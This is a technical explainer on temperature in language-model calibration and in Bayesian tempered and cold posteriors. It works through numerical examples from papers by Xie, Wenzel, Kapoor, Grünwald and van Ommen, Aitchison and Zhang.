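In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) let T vary from token to token. An extra transformer layer takes the model's internal features and outputs each token's temperature. They trained this layer on general instructions and responses, using the usual cross-entropy loss where the model's top token is right and a target of equal probability for every token where it is wrong.

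On MMLU, again with Llama 2 Chat 7B, this lowered ECE from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single T lowered it only to 0.270. The comparison overstates the value of separate temperatures, because the single T was fitted with ordinary cross-entropy. When Xie and colleagues trained their own layer with that loss, ECE was 0.226, so most of the advantage came from the new loss.

A single T also did far worse here than in the study by Shen and colleagues, where it reached an ECE of 0.119 on the same exams. The two studies average ECE differently, but the choice of calibration data probably matters more. Shen and colleagues fitted T to exam answers, whereas Xie and colleagues fitted it to whole responses, in which few tokens carry the answer and most are routine wording.

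Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared a single fitted temperature with per-token temperatures and a form of vector scaling on short open questions. They sampled ten responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and derived a confidence for each group. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the single temperature generally gave better-calibrated confidences than either alternative. They argue that the more flexible methods overfit to filler words.

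The fitted T also made uncertainty better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has less uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Temperature | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| One per token | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| One fitted T | 0.85 | 0.78 |

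In an ordinary classifier, T never changes the predicted class, but here it changes which responses the program samples, so it can change both the most common answer and the confidence in it.

### Using the pretrained model instead of labels

Luo and colleagues choose T without labels by using the pretrained model as a reference. They pick the T that brings the later model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's on questions where both models choose the same answer.

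Disagreements would push T too high. Suppose a question has two options, and the pretrained model gives A 40% and B 60%, while the later model prefers A. No temperature can bring the later model's probability for A below 50%, so the closest match is at an infinite T. (Luo and colleagues state this for any number of options. With more than two, the best T can be finite if B is a close second in the later model.)

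The method reduced the ECE of the three Llama versions to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%. A single temperature therefore removed most of the miscalibration even after reinforcement learning, at least on multiple-choice questions. The reference can be a different model. With a pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the method reduced the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Discarding every question on which the models disagree wastes data, so *SupportCal* (2026) keeps these questions and weights each by how far the pretrained model and other reference models support the new answer. It had a lower average ECE than the agreement-only method for nearly every model tested on medical and mathematical questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a fitted temperature transfers poorly between datasets because the weights are frozen, and proposes training the weights and temperature together.

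### Tempering each token or the whole text

Dividing the logits at each step does not have the same effect as raising the probability of the whole text to a power. Suppose a model writes two words. The first is "red" with probability 0.6 or "blue" with probability 0.4. The second is "apple", "car" or "door" with equal probability after "red", and always "sky" after "blue".

At T = 0.5, we square probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. Squaring the first word's probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the probability of "red" becomes 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The three words that can follow "red" are tied, so they stay at one third each. If we instead square the probabilities of the four complete texts, we get 0.04 three times and 0.16 once, which add up to 0.28.

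| Text | Original | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole text at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| red car | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| red door | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| blue sky | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Tempering each token makes "red" more likely as the first word, and tempering the whole text makes "blue" more likely. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general reason. With α = 1/T, tempering each token gives a text x the probability

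p(x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

where each Z is the total that rescales one step, and depends on the words before it. Tempering the whole text divides p(x)^α by one constant, the same for every text. In the example, Z₂ is 1/3 after "red" and 1 after "blue", so the step-by-step method triples the weight of texts that start with "red". *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that, compared with the step-by-step method, sharpening whole texts favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated.

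Software tempers each token separately because tempering the distribution over whole texts requires a normalising constant that sums over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Bayesian inference has a similar difficulty with its normalising constant. Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), proposed sampling approximately from the tempered whole-text distribution, because each token's probability then depends on how the text can continue. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that current samplers fail to reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

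For a single classification, entropy always rises with T. Mattei and Loureiro show that this guarantee fails for texts when T acts on each token. The red and blue example already breaks it:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "red", each token tempered | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Entropy, each token tempered | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Entropy, whole text tempered | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.37 |

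A higher T makes the first word less predictable, but it also moves probability from "red", which has three continuations, to "blue", which has one. The second word loses more entropy than the first gains. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, every text has a positive probability, and the entropy still falls from 1.08 at T = 0.1 to 1.05 at T = 0.5 before rising again. Both examples are tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real language models.

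### When the model returns only text

Temperature scaling needs logits or probabilities, and some services return neither. A user can instead ask the same question many times and use each answer's share of the responses as its probability. Raising these shares to the power 1/T softens a split of eight to two, but if all ten responses give the same wrong answer, its share stays 1 at every temperature. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to repeat the same wrong answer across responses.

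Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. The reply "90%" is generated text, so dividing the logits changes the chance that the model writes "90" instead of "80", and has no direct connection to whether the answer is right. One can rescale the stated number instead. At T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and 90% becomes 75%. But fitting T requires labelled answers, and rescaling can't separate questions on which the model states the same number. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models' stated confidences cluster on a few values, even after training that rewards calibration.

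In Shen and colleagues' test on MMLU, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.315, worse than the 0.260 of the uncorrected token probabilities. The stated confidence of some later models is better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest level of stated confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

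## What is a tempered likelihood, and why would a Bayesian use one?

The likelihood temperature τ changes Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood to the power 1/τ before multiplying it by the prior:

p_τ(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)^(1/τ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side needs rescaling to integrate to one. The result is the tempered posterior, also known as a power or fractional posterior. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. As τ rises, the data have less influence and the tempered posterior approaches the prior. As τ falls towards 0, it narrows around the weights that fit the data best. Statisticians often write the exponent 1/τ as α, β or η, so α = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 2.

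### A coin at three temperatures

With a flat prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the tempered posterior for r, the probability of heads, is proportional to r^(7/τ) (1 − r)^(3/τ). Its mean is the predicted probability that the next toss lands heads.

| τ | Equivalent data at τ = 1 | Peak | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 heads in 20 tosses | 0.70 | 0.682 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.131 |
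| 2 | 3.5 heads in 5 tosses | 0.70 | 0.643 | 0.169 |

Tempering counts each toss 1/τ times. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, describe τ below 1 as overcounting the data, because it has the same effect as copying the dataset 1/τ times. The copies add no information, so the extra certainty is unjustified if the prior and likelihood are right. Wenzel and colleagues therefore take better predictions at τ below 1 as a sign of a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the computation.

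A τ above 1 can correct for counting the same data more than once. Suppose a clerk enters every toss twice, so that 10 tosses with 7 heads appear in the file as 20 tosses with 14 heads. Setting τ = 2 recovers exactly the posterior for the 10 real tosses. Strongly correlated observations, such as successive frames of a video, cause a milder form of the same problem.

With plenty of data, τ changes the width of the posterior but hardly moves its centre. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, cite a proof that, under standard conditions, a fixed τ leaves the limiting mean unchanged and rescales the limiting variance. The scaling factor works out to be τ. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior mean is 0.70 at both τ = 1 and τ = 2, while the standard deviation rises from 0.014 to 0.020. If the model is wrong, raising τ in this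 setting widens the posterior but leaves it centred on the same wrong value.

### Tempering the prior as well

A cold posterior raises the prior to the power 1/τ along with the likelihood, with τ below 1:

p_cold(w | D) ∝ [p(w) × p(D | w)]^(1/τ)

For a coin with a flat prior the two definitions agree, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. They differ if the prior is proportional to r(1 − r), which favours fair coins and acts like one extra head and one extra tail. The ordinary posterior is then based on eight heads and four tails, and peaks at 8/12, or 0.67. At τ = 0.5, tempering doubles only the real tosses, giving 15 heads and seven tails and a peak at 0.68. The cold posterior doubles the extra two as well, giving 16 heads and eight tails, so its peak stays at 0.67. Lowering τ narrows a cold posterior around the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, but moves the peak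 of a tempered posterior towards the best-fitting value, here 0.7.

With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered posterior with a rescaled prior variance, as Aitchison (2020) concludes in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*. For a weight w with prior variance σ², the log prior is −w²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Dividing it by τ gives −w²/(2τσ²), which is, up to a constant, the log of a Gaussian with variance τσ². For example, a cold posterior with τ = 0.01 and a prior standard deviation of 1 equals a tempered posterior with τ = 0.01 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

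Most Bayesian neural networks have Gaussian priors, so results about posteriors in which only the likelihood is tempered usually carry over to those in which the prior is tempered too, once the prior variance is adjusted. This doesn't work for some other priors. For example, a Cauchy prior has a density proportional to 1/(1 + w²), and squaring it makes the tails fall off as w⁻⁴ instead of w⁻², which changing the prior's scale cannot do.

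### A label as a number of counts

For classifiers, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, interpret 1/τ as a number of labels. They use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the coin's posterior to more than two outcomes. Suppose there are C classes, and every possible set of class probabilities is equally likely beforehand. After n observations, of which n_k belong to class k, the expected probability of class k is

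(1 + n_k) / (C + n)

For the coin this gives 8/12, as before. A training image usually has one label, so n and n_k are both 1 for the observed class, and its expected probability is 2/(C + 1). Tempering turns that single count into 1/τ counts:

(1 + 1/τ) / (C + 1/τ)

| τ | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 91.8% | 50.5% |

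With 100 classes, the expected confidence in the observed label is 2/101 (about 2%) at τ = 1 and 101/200 (about 50%) at τ = 0.01. Kapoor and colleagues argue that 2% badly misrepresents what people believe about benchmarks such as CIFAR, where almost every label is correct. In their view, a τ below 1 expresses the belief that the training labels contain little aleatoric uncertainty. By the same logic, a τ above 1 would suit labels less reliable than the model assumes.

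These percentages assume that each image's class probabilities are free to take any value. In a real network, all images share the same weights, and the prior on those weights implies a different prior on the class probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this implied prior is poorly understood and that actual confidence may be higher or lower. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how confident a Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-100 would be, though the formula shows why one label is weak evidence when there are many classes.

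Researchers also dispute whether a tempered likelihood is a likelihood at all. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, tempering at τ = 0.5 changes these to 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68. Wenzel and colleagues object that probabilities must sum to 1. Kapoor and colleagues defend assigning the missing 0.32 to an extra class that never appears in the training data, an interpretation that Wenzel and colleagues reject as incoherent. In Aitchison's theory, the missing 0.32 is the probability that two people labelling the photograph independently would disagree. They would both answer "cat" with probability 0.64 and both answer "dog" with probability 0.04. Neither interpretation works for τ above 1, because the values then sum to more than 1. At τ = 2, for example, they sum to 1.34.

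Kapoor and colleagues also reply that observing a label 1/τ times is a valid model. The mathematics is valid, but the dataset contains the label only once, so the choice of τ still needs a justification, such as knowledge that the labels are clean. They show how to express the same knowledge without tempering. With 100 classes, lowering the prior count of every class from 1 to 0.01 and counting the label once gives an expected confidence of 1.01/2, or 50.5% again.

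### When ordinary Bayesian regression fails

The main statistical arguments for a τ above 1 start from misspecification. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which ordinary Bayesian regression goes wrong even though the correct curve is among its candidates.

A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around 0. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials of degree up to 50, each with the same noise variance at every x. The best candidate is the flat line y = 0, and the prior gives it substantial probability. The only false assumption is that the noise variance is constant, since half the points have no noise.

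With 100 data points, the ordinary posterior favours complicated curves that stray from the correct line at most inputs, even though these noiseless points lie exactly on it. The main experiment used 50 separate input variables, four of which mattered. Squared prediction error was about three times that of the best candidate until the sample reached roughly 100 points. With 100 variables, the error took more data to fall. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayesian regression did very well with either number of variables.

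Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to averaging. The posterior predictive is a mixture of many candidate curves and may not resemble any one of them. In the polynomial example, the mixture's variance is very small at x = 0 and larger elsewhere, which no single candidate with constant noise can produce. The mixture gains more log-likelihood at x = 0 than it loses at other inputs, so it has a lower NLL than the best single candidate, even though its average curve is worse.

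Such a result would be nearly impossible if the assumptions were true. If a candidate is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from that candidate, the probability that the mixture's total NLL is at least K lower than the candidate's is at most e^(−K). After about 90 points, the main experiment had produced an event with probability below e^(−30) under the assumptions.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses τ from the data:

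1. Take a grid of temperatures. The main experiment used values from 1 to 256.
2. For each τ, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
3. Compute −log p(y | x, w) for the new point, and average it over that posterior.
4. Add up these averages and keep the τ with the lowest total.

The third step averages the candidates' losses, whereas ordinary NLL takes the logarithm of their averaged prediction. Suppose one of two equally plausible candidate settings of the weights gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. The difference is large when plausible candidates disagree, so SafeBayes penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing bad candidates. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose τ by the ordinary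 loss instead, τ stayed close to 1 and predictions did not improve.

SafeBayes usually picked an exponent of about 0.4, or τ = 2.5. It needed roughly twice as many points to reach a given error as it did with constant noise, about what one would expect if half the points carry little information. The evidence for this regression is experimental. An earlier convergence proof for SafeBayes doesn't apply here because it requires a limit on how much the likelihoods of two candidates can differ, and Gaussian noise violates that limit.

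A strict Bayesian would call tempering ad hoc because Bayes' rule has no τ. They would fix the noise model instead. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that anyone who looked at a plot of these data would probably do so. They reply that people often use models they know to be wrong because the models contain a good predictor for the task, and that ordinary Bayesian inference may fail to find that predictor. This is a reasonable practical defence, but they call their example extreme and leave open how often the problem arises in real data.

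Their example also gives no reason to use a τ above 1 when NLL is the goal. Ordinary Bayesian prediction did well on NLL, but it failed on squared error and on the model's estimate of its own squared error. They recommend it to anyone who cares only about NLL.

Tempering can also compensate for a bad prior. In a second experiment with constant noise, SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayesian regression because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested. A narrower prior would have fixed this directly. So an improvement from tempering doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

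### Updating beliefs with a loss

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) give a more principled reason for multiplying a prior by something other than the usual likelihood. An analyst may want to know the median income in a city without modelling the whole distribution of incomes. The median is the value of θ that minimises the expected value of |θ − x|, where x is the income of a randomly chosen resident, so the analyst can use this loss to relate the data to θ.

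To update the prior π, they look for the distribution ν over θ that minimises

average loss under ν + KL(ν ‖ π)

The first term measures fit to the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which penalises moving away from earlier beliefs. Up to a constant, their sum equals the divergence between ν and the distribution proportional to π(θ) exp(−loss), so the sum is smallest when ν is that distribution. When the loss is the NLL, exp(−loss) is the likelihood, and that distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

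Bissiri and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only suitable penalty if updating on two observations one at a time must give the same answer as updating on both together.

Their argument supports this form of update more strongly than it supports any particular τ, because the update stays consistent in their sense whatever weight (equivalent to 1/τ) multiplies the loss. For the median, the analyst has to choose the weight, since measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the loss by 1,000. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that this weight must be calibrated against the prior, because a person who holds the resulting beliefs should be willing to bet at the odds they imply. The NLL has no arbitrary unit, and Bissiri and colleagues treat the update as fully specified in that case, with a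 weight of 1. They discuss powers of the likelihood as one way to adjust the influence of the data, but their theorem doesn't show that this adjustment is needed.

Tempering can also make the probability of a sequence depend on whether one predicts the outcomes together or one at a time, which does not happen in ordinary Bayesian inference. For a coin with a flat prior on its probability of heads, the probability that the next two tosses both land heads, averaged over the prior, is 1/3. If one instead predicts the tosses in turn with τ = 2, the first has probability 1/2 of landing heads, and after one head the tempered posterior gives the second a probability of 0.6, for a product of 0.30. At τ = 1 the second probability would be 2/3, and both calculations would give 1/3. Grünwald and van Ommen note that this inconsistency generally arises when τ differs from 1.

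One can reply that Bissiri and colleagues set out to update beliefs about a parameter, and that a loss such as |θ − x| doesn't define probabilities for future data. That reply works when the parameter is a median, but it is weaker for a classifier, whose purpose is to assign probabilities to future labels.

### Theorems for τ above 1

Tempering also makes it easier to guarantee that the posterior eventually settles near the truth. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) proves that, for any fixed τ above 1, the tempered posterior does so if the prior gives enough probability to models close to the true one. Standard theorems for the ordinary posterior also limit how complicated the set of models can be and how much prior probability the most complicated ones receive. These extra conditions can be hard to check, and they rule out some priors with heavy tails.

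The exponent matters because it changes the average likelihood ratio. Suppose a coin is fair and a wrong model gives heads probability 0.8. For one toss, the wrong model's likelihood divided by the true model's is 1.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which average to 1. Over many tosses the ratio usually becomes tiny, but the average stays at 1 because rare runs of heads make the ratio enormous. Tempering with τ = 2 replaces each ratio with its square root, so the average falls to 0.949 for one toss and about 0.005 for 100.

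For every wrong model and every τ above 1, the average tempered ratio likewise shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. Wrong models that fit the data well by chance hardly matter when there are only a few models, but with infinitely many, there may be one at every sample size. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an example in which the ordinary posterior settles on distributions far from the truth, even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. A posterior with τ above 1 converges to the truth in the same example.

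The bound on the error contains the factor 1/(1 − 1/τ), which is 2 at τ = 2, 11 at τ = 1.1, and infinite at τ = 1. The infinite value is a limitation of the bound. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that, for any fixed dataset, the tempered posterior approaches the ordinary posterior as τ falls to 1, and the ordinary one often behaves well.

Setting τ above 1 gives protection that doesn't depend on conditions the statistician may be unable to verify. A Bayesian who trusts the model and the prior can object that it discards information, but this loss worsens the rate of convergence by at most a constant factor. The theorem doesn't show which τ is best, and it doesn't support τ below 1.

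If no candidate is exactly right, the theorem describes convergence to the closest one. The measure of closeness is meaningful if, for example, the set of candidates is convex, meaning any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. The set of regressions in Grünwald and van Ommen's example is not convex, and a τ only slightly above 1 was not enough there.

### Where τ enters the computation

For neural networks, researchers apply τ through whichever method they use to approximate the posterior. One such method, Langevin sampling, adds random noise to gradient descent. Let U(w) be the NLL on the training set minus the log prior. In its simplest form, each step is

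w ← w − h∇U(w) + √(2hτ) ε

where h is a small step size and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. Over many small steps, the weights visit each region with a frequency proportional to exp(−U(w)/τ), which is the cold posterior when τ is below 1. Setting τ = 0.01 makes the noise a tenth as large as at τ = 1. At τ = 0 there is no noise, and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent towards a MAP estimate. To sample the tempered posterior instead, Kapoor and colleagues keep the noise at its τ = 1 level and multiply only the log-likelihood by 1/τ.

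Wenzel and colleagues found temperatures from 1/5 down to less than 1/1,000 in earlier papers that used this kind of sampling. One of those papers used a temperature of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of a programming mistake.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions q over the weights, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member that maximises

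average of log p(D | w) under q − τ × KL(q ‖ prior)

Dividing this expression by τ moves the factor 1/τ onto the log-likelihood and leaves the KL term with a weight of 1. The result is the negative of the sum that Bissiri and colleagues minimise, with the NLL divided by τ as the loss. If q could be any distribution, the tempered posterior would be the best choice. Deep learning papers often introduce the weight on the KL term as a practical adjustment, and Wenzel and colleagues list values from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵.

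An approximation chosen from a restricted family can miss much of the posterior's shape. *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations* (2017) nevertheless proves that, for τ above 1, the approximation also concentrates near the true parameter if the family contains distributions that are close to that parameter without being too far from the prior.

In scientific simulation, each new dataset or value of the exponent τ usually needs another long sampling run. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) trains one neural network that takes both the data and τ as inputs and draws from an approximate tempered posterior in a single pass. A scientist who distrusts the simulator can then vary τ and see how much the conclusions change.

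### What τ does to a single set of weights

Raising the likelihood to a positive power doesn't change where it is largest, so the maximum-likelihood weights are the same at every τ. That is why the coin's posterior peaked at 0.7 throughout the first table, where the prior was flat. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the peak of the tempered posterior minimises

NLL(w) + τ‖w‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights. This is ordinary training with weight decay, and τ multiplies the strength of the decay. If the loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, the penalty is proportional to τ/n, so its influence fades as data accumulate. Ray and colleagues show that if τ grows along with the dataset, it has to grow more slowly than √n for the posterior mean to remain asymptotically equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

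The match with regularisation holds only for the posterior's peak. In a regression with one weight, a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1, Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 7, the tempered posterior has mean 7/(10 + τ) and variance τ/(10 + τ). An ordinary posterior with a prior variance of 1/τ has the same mean, but its variance is 1/(10 + τ).

| τ | Mean of both posteriors | Variance with tempering | Variance with rescaled prior |
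|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Tempering the likelihood and narrowing the prior pull the weight towards zero by the same amount as τ rises, but tempering widens the posterior and narrowing the prior makes it narrower. Predictions from the single most probable weight are the same under both methods. Predictions from a Bayesian average differ because the average also depends on the posterior's spread.

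## Are a softmax temperature and a likelihood temperature the same thing?

The two temperatures differ because only temperature scaling renormalizes the probabilities. It raises a network's class probabilities to the power 1/T and divides them by their new total so that they sum to 1. Tempering raises the probability of each training label to the power 1/τ without this division. Researchers sometimes use one name for both. Wilson and Izmailov, for example, discuss tempered posteriors under the heading "Temperature Scaling".

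In a classifier, skipping the division changes the posterior, because the total we would divide by depends on the weights, and Bayes' rule lets us drop only factors that don't.

### The missing total

Suppose a classifier with weights w gives an input x the logits z, and let pₖ be the ordinary softmax probability of class k. Raising it to the power 1/τ gives

pₖ^(1/τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))^(1/τ)

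The denominator is the same for every class. Let Z(x, w) be the total of these powers over all classes:

Z(x, w) = Σₖ pₖ^(1/τ) = Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))^(1/τ)

Dividing pₖ^(1/τ) by Z cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ), which is the softmax at temperature τ. The tempered probability of the true label y is therefore a product of two factors:

p_y^(1/τ) = softmax(z/τ)_y × Z(x, w)

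For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Setting τ = 0.5 squares them, giving 0.751, 0.014 and 0.0003, which sum to Z = 0.765. Dividing by Z gives 0.982, 0.018 and 0.000, the same probabilities that temperature scaling gives at T = 0.5.

Substituting the product into the tempered posterior gives

p_τ(w | D) ∝ [p(w) × Πᵢ Z(xᵢ, w)] × Πᵢ softmax(zᵢ/τ)_yᵢ

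where i runs over the training examples and zᵢ are the logits for input xᵢ. The last product is a proper likelihood, because its probabilities sum to 1 over the classes. The part in square brackets contains the training inputs but none of their labels, so it can serve as a prior once we rescale it. A tempered posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior for a different model, whose likelihood has softmax temperature τ and whose prior has an extra factor of Z for every training input.

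In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) credits this result for classifiers to Zeno and colleagues (2020) and proves a general version. The general version holds for any positive τ and any likelihood that is a product over training examples, with an integral in place of the sum when y is a number. The same rewriting works for variational inference, so a variational method that weights the KL term by τ also approximates an ordinary posterior for the altered model. For a cold posterior, the only change is that p(w)^(1/τ) replaces p(w) inside the brackets.

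### What the missing total does to the prior

When τ is below 1, Z is largest for confident predictions. It equals 1 if one class has all the probability and falls to K^(1 − 1/τ) if K classes share the probability equally. With ten classes and τ = 0.5, Z ranges from 0.1 to 1. The table shows the two factors for one training image in a two-class problem at τ = 0.5.

| Probability of the true class | Tempered likelihood | Softmax at τ = 0.5 | Z |
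|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.820 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.988 | 0.820 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Z is the same whether the true class has probability 0.10 or 0.90, because it measures how extreme a prediction is, not whether it is right. Zhang points out that the altered prior does not depend on how accurately a network classifies the training data.

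The renormalised likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it is only slightly higher for a very confident correct prediction than for a confident one. When the probability of the true class rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the tempered likelihood rises by 21%, the renormalised likelihood by only 1.2%, and Z by 20%. So once a network classifies an image correctly, nearly all the gain in tempered likelihood from becoming more confident comes from Z.

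The same difference appears in the gradients used in Langevin sampling. With tempering, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the true class's logit is (1/τ)(1 − p_y). Renormalisation replaces p_y in this formula with the true class's softmax probability at temperature τ. For two classes with τ = 0.5 and p_y = 0.90, the derivative is 0.20 with tempering and 0.024 with renormalisation.

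Small differences in Z multiply across a dataset. Suppose one setting of the weights is 90% confident on each of 100 training images and another is 99% confident. At τ = 0.5, the altered prior favours the more confident setting by a factor of (0.980/0.820)¹⁰⁰, or about 56 million, before the labels are taken into account. When τ is above 1, Z is smallest for confident predictions, so the altered prior favours uncertain ones.

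For some datasets, Bayes' rule produces this prior. At τ = 0.5, Z = Σₖ pₖ² is the probability that two people labelling the image independently would agree, as in Aitchison's theory. Suppose a dataset's creators kept only the images on which two people agreed. Learning that an image passed this filter multiplies the prior by Z, even for someone who hasn't seen the label. The probability of the label, given that the two people agreed, is the softmax at τ = 0.5. A Bayesian who knew about the filter would get exactly the tempered posterior. Without such a filter, the extra factor needs some other justification.

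### One toss of a coin

Kapoor and colleagues show how much the missing total matters with a coin whose probability of heads, r, is unknown. The prior on r is flat, and a single toss lands heads. The tempered posterior is proportional to r^(1/τ), and its mean is (1 + τ)/(1 + 2τ). As τ falls towards 0, the posterior concentrates at r = 1.

With renormalisation, the likelihood of the head becomes

r^(1/τ) / (r^(1/τ) + (1 − r)^(1/τ))

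As τ falls towards 0, this approaches 1 for every r above one half and 0 for every r below it. The posterior therefore becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. One head can't raise the mean of r above that, however small τ is.

| τ | Mean of r, tempered | Mean of r, renormalised | Chance of another head in the renormalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.715 | 0.785 |
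| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.748 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.995 |

At a very low τ, the renormalised model describes a coin that almost always lands on its favoured side. One head shows which side that is, but not how far r is above one half. The altered prior adds a preference for extreme values of r. At τ = 0.5, it is proportional to r² + (1 − r)², which is twice as high at r = 0 and r = 1 as at r = 0.5. Seeing a head then rules out most of the region near r = 0, so the posterior moves towards 1.

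Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the renormalised likelihood undermines the evidence from the toss. This is true if r is still the probability of heads, but in the renormalised model r is only a parameter, and the probability of heads is the sharpened value given by the formula above. The last column of the table gives the average of this value over the posterior. As τ falls, the renormalised model's predictions become nearly certain, even though its posterior for r stays broad. At τ = 0.1 they are more confident than those of the tempered posterior, which gives another head a probability of 0.917.

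Kapoor and colleagues also compared the two likelihoods by using Langevin sampling to draw weights for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures. The renormalised likelihood did no better than the tempered one at any temperature, and it did not remove the cold posterior effect. Tempering only the likelihood reproduced the results of a cold posterior once they adjusted the prior variance and step size to match. For this network, then, the benefit of a low τ depended on not renormalising the likelihood.

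### Regression with fixed noise

In the most common kind of regression, the division makes no difference to the posterior. Suppose a network predicts a number f(x, w), and the observed y equals that number plus Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². The likelihood is proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/(2σ²)), and raising it to the power 1/τ gives

exp(−(y − f)² / (2τσ²))

Apart from a constant, this is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance τσ². The constant, and therefore Z, depends on σ and τ but not on the weights w, so the prior doesn't change. Tempering the likelihood is therefore exactly equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by τ.

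In the earlier regression with one weight, for example, the ordinary posterior with a noise variance of 2 instead of 1 has the same mean (0.583) and variance (0.167) as the tempered posterior at τ = 2.

A cold posterior also multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by τ. In a linear regression, the two changes leave the posterior mean unchanged and multiply the posterior variance by τ. In the one-weight example, the mean is 0.636 at every τ and the variance is τ/11. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam and Smith, 2020) makes a similar point about Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions instead of weights. There, any positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a modified prior.

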